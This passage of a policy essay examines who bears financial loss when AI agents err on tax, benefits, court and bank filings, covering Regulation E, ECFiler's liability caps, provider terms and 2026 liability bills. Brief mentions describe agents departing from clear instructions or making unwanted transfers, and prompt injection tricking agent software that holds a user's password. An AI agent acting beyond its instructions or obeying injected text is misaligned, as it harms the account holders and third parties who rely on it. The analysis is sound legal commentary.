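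Courts disagree about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI, but that case concerned a teenager's death, whereas a wrong tax return usually causes only financial loss. Under the economic loss rule, courts in most states generally do not let people recover purely financial losses through negligence or product liability claims, except from lawyers, accountants and others whose job is to protect a client's interests. An AI provider will deny that it belongs to this group. The Ninth Circuit ruled for Perplexity without deciding any tort claims, so that case gives little guidance.

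European law has a similar gap. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It covers injury, property damage and destroyed data, but not purely financial loss. The European Commission has withdrawn a separate directive on AI liability. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses renewed calls for legislation with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament.

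With tort law so uncertain, many account holders would have to rely on their contract with the provider, which the provider wrote.

### How banks divide the loss

For decades, Regulation E has limited how much American bank customers can lose when a thief uses their credentials to make debit card payments or other electronic transfers. The limit is $50 if the customer reports a stolen card within two business days of discovering the theft, and up to $500 after that. A customer who ignores a bank statement for more than 60 days can lose more. Carelessness, such as writing the PIN on the card, does not raise the limits.

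The protection disappears if the customer lent the card. Suppose a father gives his daughter his card and code to withdraw $50, and she takes $500. He bears the whole loss, because the official commentary makes customers fully liable when someone they trusted with a card exceeds the authority they gave. Once he tells the bank that she may no longer use the account, the bank bears the loss from any later withdrawals she makes.

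If a customer gave an agent a banking password and it paid the wrong person, the bank would probably treat the payment the same way. The bank could argue that the agent was the customer's tool, or that the customer had trusted the provider with the password. If a thief stole the password from the provider, the customer would have a good argument that the limits apply, because they never gave it to the thief. Prompt injection is harder to classify because the attacker never obtains the password but tricks the software that has it, and the regulation doesn't settle whether that counts as theft.

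When a customer disputes a transfer, the bank must prove that it was authorized. The bank also usually has to investigate within ten business days, or temporarily return the money if it needs longer. A resident who disputes a filing made through a government portal, such as one for benefits, generally has no right to either protection.

Regulation E does not cover the cards that hold benefits from SNAP, the federal food assistance program. Congress let states use federal money to replace SNAP benefits stolen through December 20, 2024, but that authority then lapsed. As a result, some of the people least able to absorb a loss have less protection than someone with a debit card.

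### ECFiler and a $50,000 claim

ECFiler is a service that files in federal court with a lawyer's PACER credentials. It uses AI to identify the case and draft the docket entry, and it requires the lawyer to approve the result. Under ECFiler's *Terms of Service* (2026), the lawyer is solely responsible for every filing.

Suppose a bankrupt company owes a client $50,000. The client's lawyer uses ECFiler to file a proof of claim, the form a creditor submits to get paid. The software uses the case number of another bankruptcy, the lawyer approves the filing without noticing the error, and the form goes into the wrong case. The deadline passes and the court refuses a late claim. Assume the client would otherwise have received the full $50,000.

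The client can sue the lawyer for malpractice. If the lawyer or an insurer pays the $50,000, the lawyer can recover very little of it from ECFiler, which limits its total liability to the fees from the previous 12 months or $100, whichever is greater. After a year at $99 a month, that limit is $1,188, or about 2.4 percent of the loss.

The lawyer might not even get that. ECFiler excludes liability for indirect losses, among which it lists missed deadlines, court sanctions and malpractice claims. Its AI checks for mismatched case numbers before submission, but the company doesn't promise to catch them. The lawyer would also have to arbitrate the dispute in Delaware. Each side would normally pay its own legal costs, so a claim worth at most $1,188 would hardly be worth bringing.

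The client never agreed to these terms and could try suing ECFiler directly. Frankfurt Kurnit points out that contracts cannot remove basic tort duties to third parties, though the economic loss rule might still defeat the claim. The lawyer has agreed to indemnify ECFiler, with no cap, against losses from any claim related to filings made through the account. If the client won $50,000 and ECFiler had spent $20,000 on its defense, ECFiler could ask the lawyer for all $70,000. Malpractice policies often exclude liabilities that a lawyer takes on by contract, so the insurer might refuse to pay.

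In this example the lawyer approved the wrong number, so leaving most of the loss with them is defensible. But the same $1,188 cap would apply if ECFiler changed a correct number after the lawyer approved it, or if hackers stole the lawyer's password from ECFiler's servers.

### What larger companies promise

Large providers' caps can be even lower. OpenAI's December 2024 US terms of use set the same limit of 12 months' fees or $100, which is $240 for someone paying $20 a month. Anthropic's consumer terms have used six months' fees or $100, which would be $120 at the same price. OpenAI asked only businesses and organizations to indemnify it, so a resident using the service at home would not have had to cover OpenAI's legal bills.

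OpenAI can also point to rules its customer broke. Its *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) prohibits concealing AI's role in a task. If a resident's agent files under their name on a portal with no place to mention AI, the resident has not clearly broken that rule, but OpenAI could cite it in a dispute.

Companies that receive instructions from agents protect themselves too. The terms of MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet, make users fully responsible for any agent they give their credentials to (ConductAtlas, *User Responsibility for AI Agent Actions*, 2026). If an agent made an unwanted transfer from the wallet, both the agent's provider and the wallet company could point to terms that put the loss on the customer. MetaMask does acknowledge that consumers in Britain and the EU have rights that a contract cannot remove.

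### The case for leaving the loss with the account holder

The account holder chose the agent and benefits from the time it saves. They also know facts that nobody else does, such as whether a deposit was income or a loan from a friend. If they cannot pass the loss on, they have a reason to read the agent's draft before it is submitted.

This rule is also easy to administer. An agency can't investigate every claim that "my agent did it," and some people would falsely make that claim about filings they regret. Courts and the IRS already hold people to deadlines that their lawyers or accountants missed.

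Two law professors, Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, offer some support for this view in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). Because software has no intentions, they argue, the law should judge the people and companies behind it by objective standards, such as whether they took reasonable care. They add that nobody should owe less care because they used an AI agent instead of a human one. A lawyer who replaces a paralegal with software would therefore have to supervise the software at least as well.

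But careful reading does not stop a thief who breaks into the provider's servers, and it comes too late if the agent has already filed. It is also hardest for people who use an agent because they cannot manage the form themselves.

### The case for charging the provider

The standard economic argument is that a loss should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. A provider can fix a faulty confirmation step once for millions of users, who cannot inspect the model or see its failure rate. It can also spread the cost of mistakes across those users. If one filing in 10,000 went wrong and each mistake cost $2,000, charging an extra 20 cents per filing would cover the losses.

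Noam Kolt, another law professor, argues in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) that users are poorly placed to control their agents. People usually manage a human agent by rewarding good work, watching for bad work and punishing it. Kolt says these methods may fail with software that makes opaque decisions at great speed and scale. An account holder can't dock an agent's pay, and having to watch every click would leave little reason to use one.

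Ayres and Balkin's approach also supports claims against providers, since a court could decide whether a company designed its agent with reasonable care without determining what the agent intended. The user could still be liable too, because a provider might be careless in leaving out a confirmation step while its customer was careless in giving the agent access to all their accounts.

Providers can fairly object that they may not know which facts on a form are true, and that unlimited liability could drive out small companies or lead large ones to block government sites. Residents who depend on an agent would then lose access because of a rule meant to protect them. A narrower rule could make the provider bear the loss only when its log shows that the agent departed from a clear instruction. That rule would work only if providers could not benefit from deleting the log.

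### What agencies could contribute

Agencies decide whether a mistake is easy to reverse. British taxpayers can generally amend a Self Assessment return within 12 months of the filing deadline, and a US federal court can reopen a judgment because of a mistake or excusable neglect if a party asks within a year. Giving residents a short period to withdraw an unintended filing would reduce the loss before anyone argued about who should bear it.

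An agency can also offer a safe channel, such as a token that allows drafting but not filing. If it offers none and accepts a password alone for a change of bank details, it has contributed to the risk.

The main objection is that the agency did not choose the agent, and taxpayers would pay for the extra staff and software. Corrections can also hurt other people. For example, an opponent who relied on a notice dismissing a lawsuit may have released witnesses or spent money that they cannot recover.

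Agencies are unlikely to pay damages for these losses. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows some negligence suits against the US government but excludes claims over most policy choices and claims arising from tax collection. A resident would therefore have trouble suing an agency for not giving its portal a safer login. The agency would contribute mostly by building better systems and correcting records.

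### The bills in Congress

The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new rules, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that creators should be liable for what they build. According to Stanciuc, the law professor Gabriel Weil sees a gap in that approach because existing law might hold nobody liable when an agent does something that would be criminal if a person did it.

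Senator Josh Hawley said his bill with Senator Chris Murphy would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). But the bill concerns hacking, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026), so it would not help someone whose agent got a tax return wrong. At a hearing on September 30, the law professor Paul Ohm went further and urged Congress to make developers strictly liable, meaning liable even without proof of carelessness.

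Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. It aims to make it easier for third parties to sue (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). An older Senate proposal, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, would apply product liability law to AI systems and let private individuals sue. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, it defines a "deployer" as anyone who uses an AI system, even for personal purposes. Under that definition, a resident who uses an AI agent to handle benefits would be a deployer.

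The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Three members of the House released the bill as a discussion draft on December 2, 2026. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months. The sponsors describe it as a floor that states could build on (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

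A clause of that kind fits government filings only partly. A lawyer's client or the other side in a lawsuit is plausibly a third party, but the account holder who asked the agent to act probably is not. A taxpayer whose agent filed too early might therefore get nothing, while an opponent harmed by an unauthorized court filing could sue. The clause would not cover an income figure that the user dictated, because entering it was not an unintended action, or a stolen password, because the model did not steal it. Prompt injection is more likely to be covered, though a developer might argue that the attacker intended the result.

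The clause also applies to the model's developer, which may not be the company that provides the agent. If a small tax startup built a careless product on another company's model, the developer might have to pay for losses caused by the startup's failure to include a confirmation step. A model bill for states from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, addresses this by letting courts hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable. A victim could collect the full amount from any of them, and the companies would divide it according to how much each contributed to the harm.

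That model bill would also void contracts between businesses that shift a frontier developer's liability to someone else, so a large AI company could not pass its losses to a service like ECFiler. But the lawyers who use ECFiler would still have to indemnify it, unless ECFiler were itself a frontier developer.
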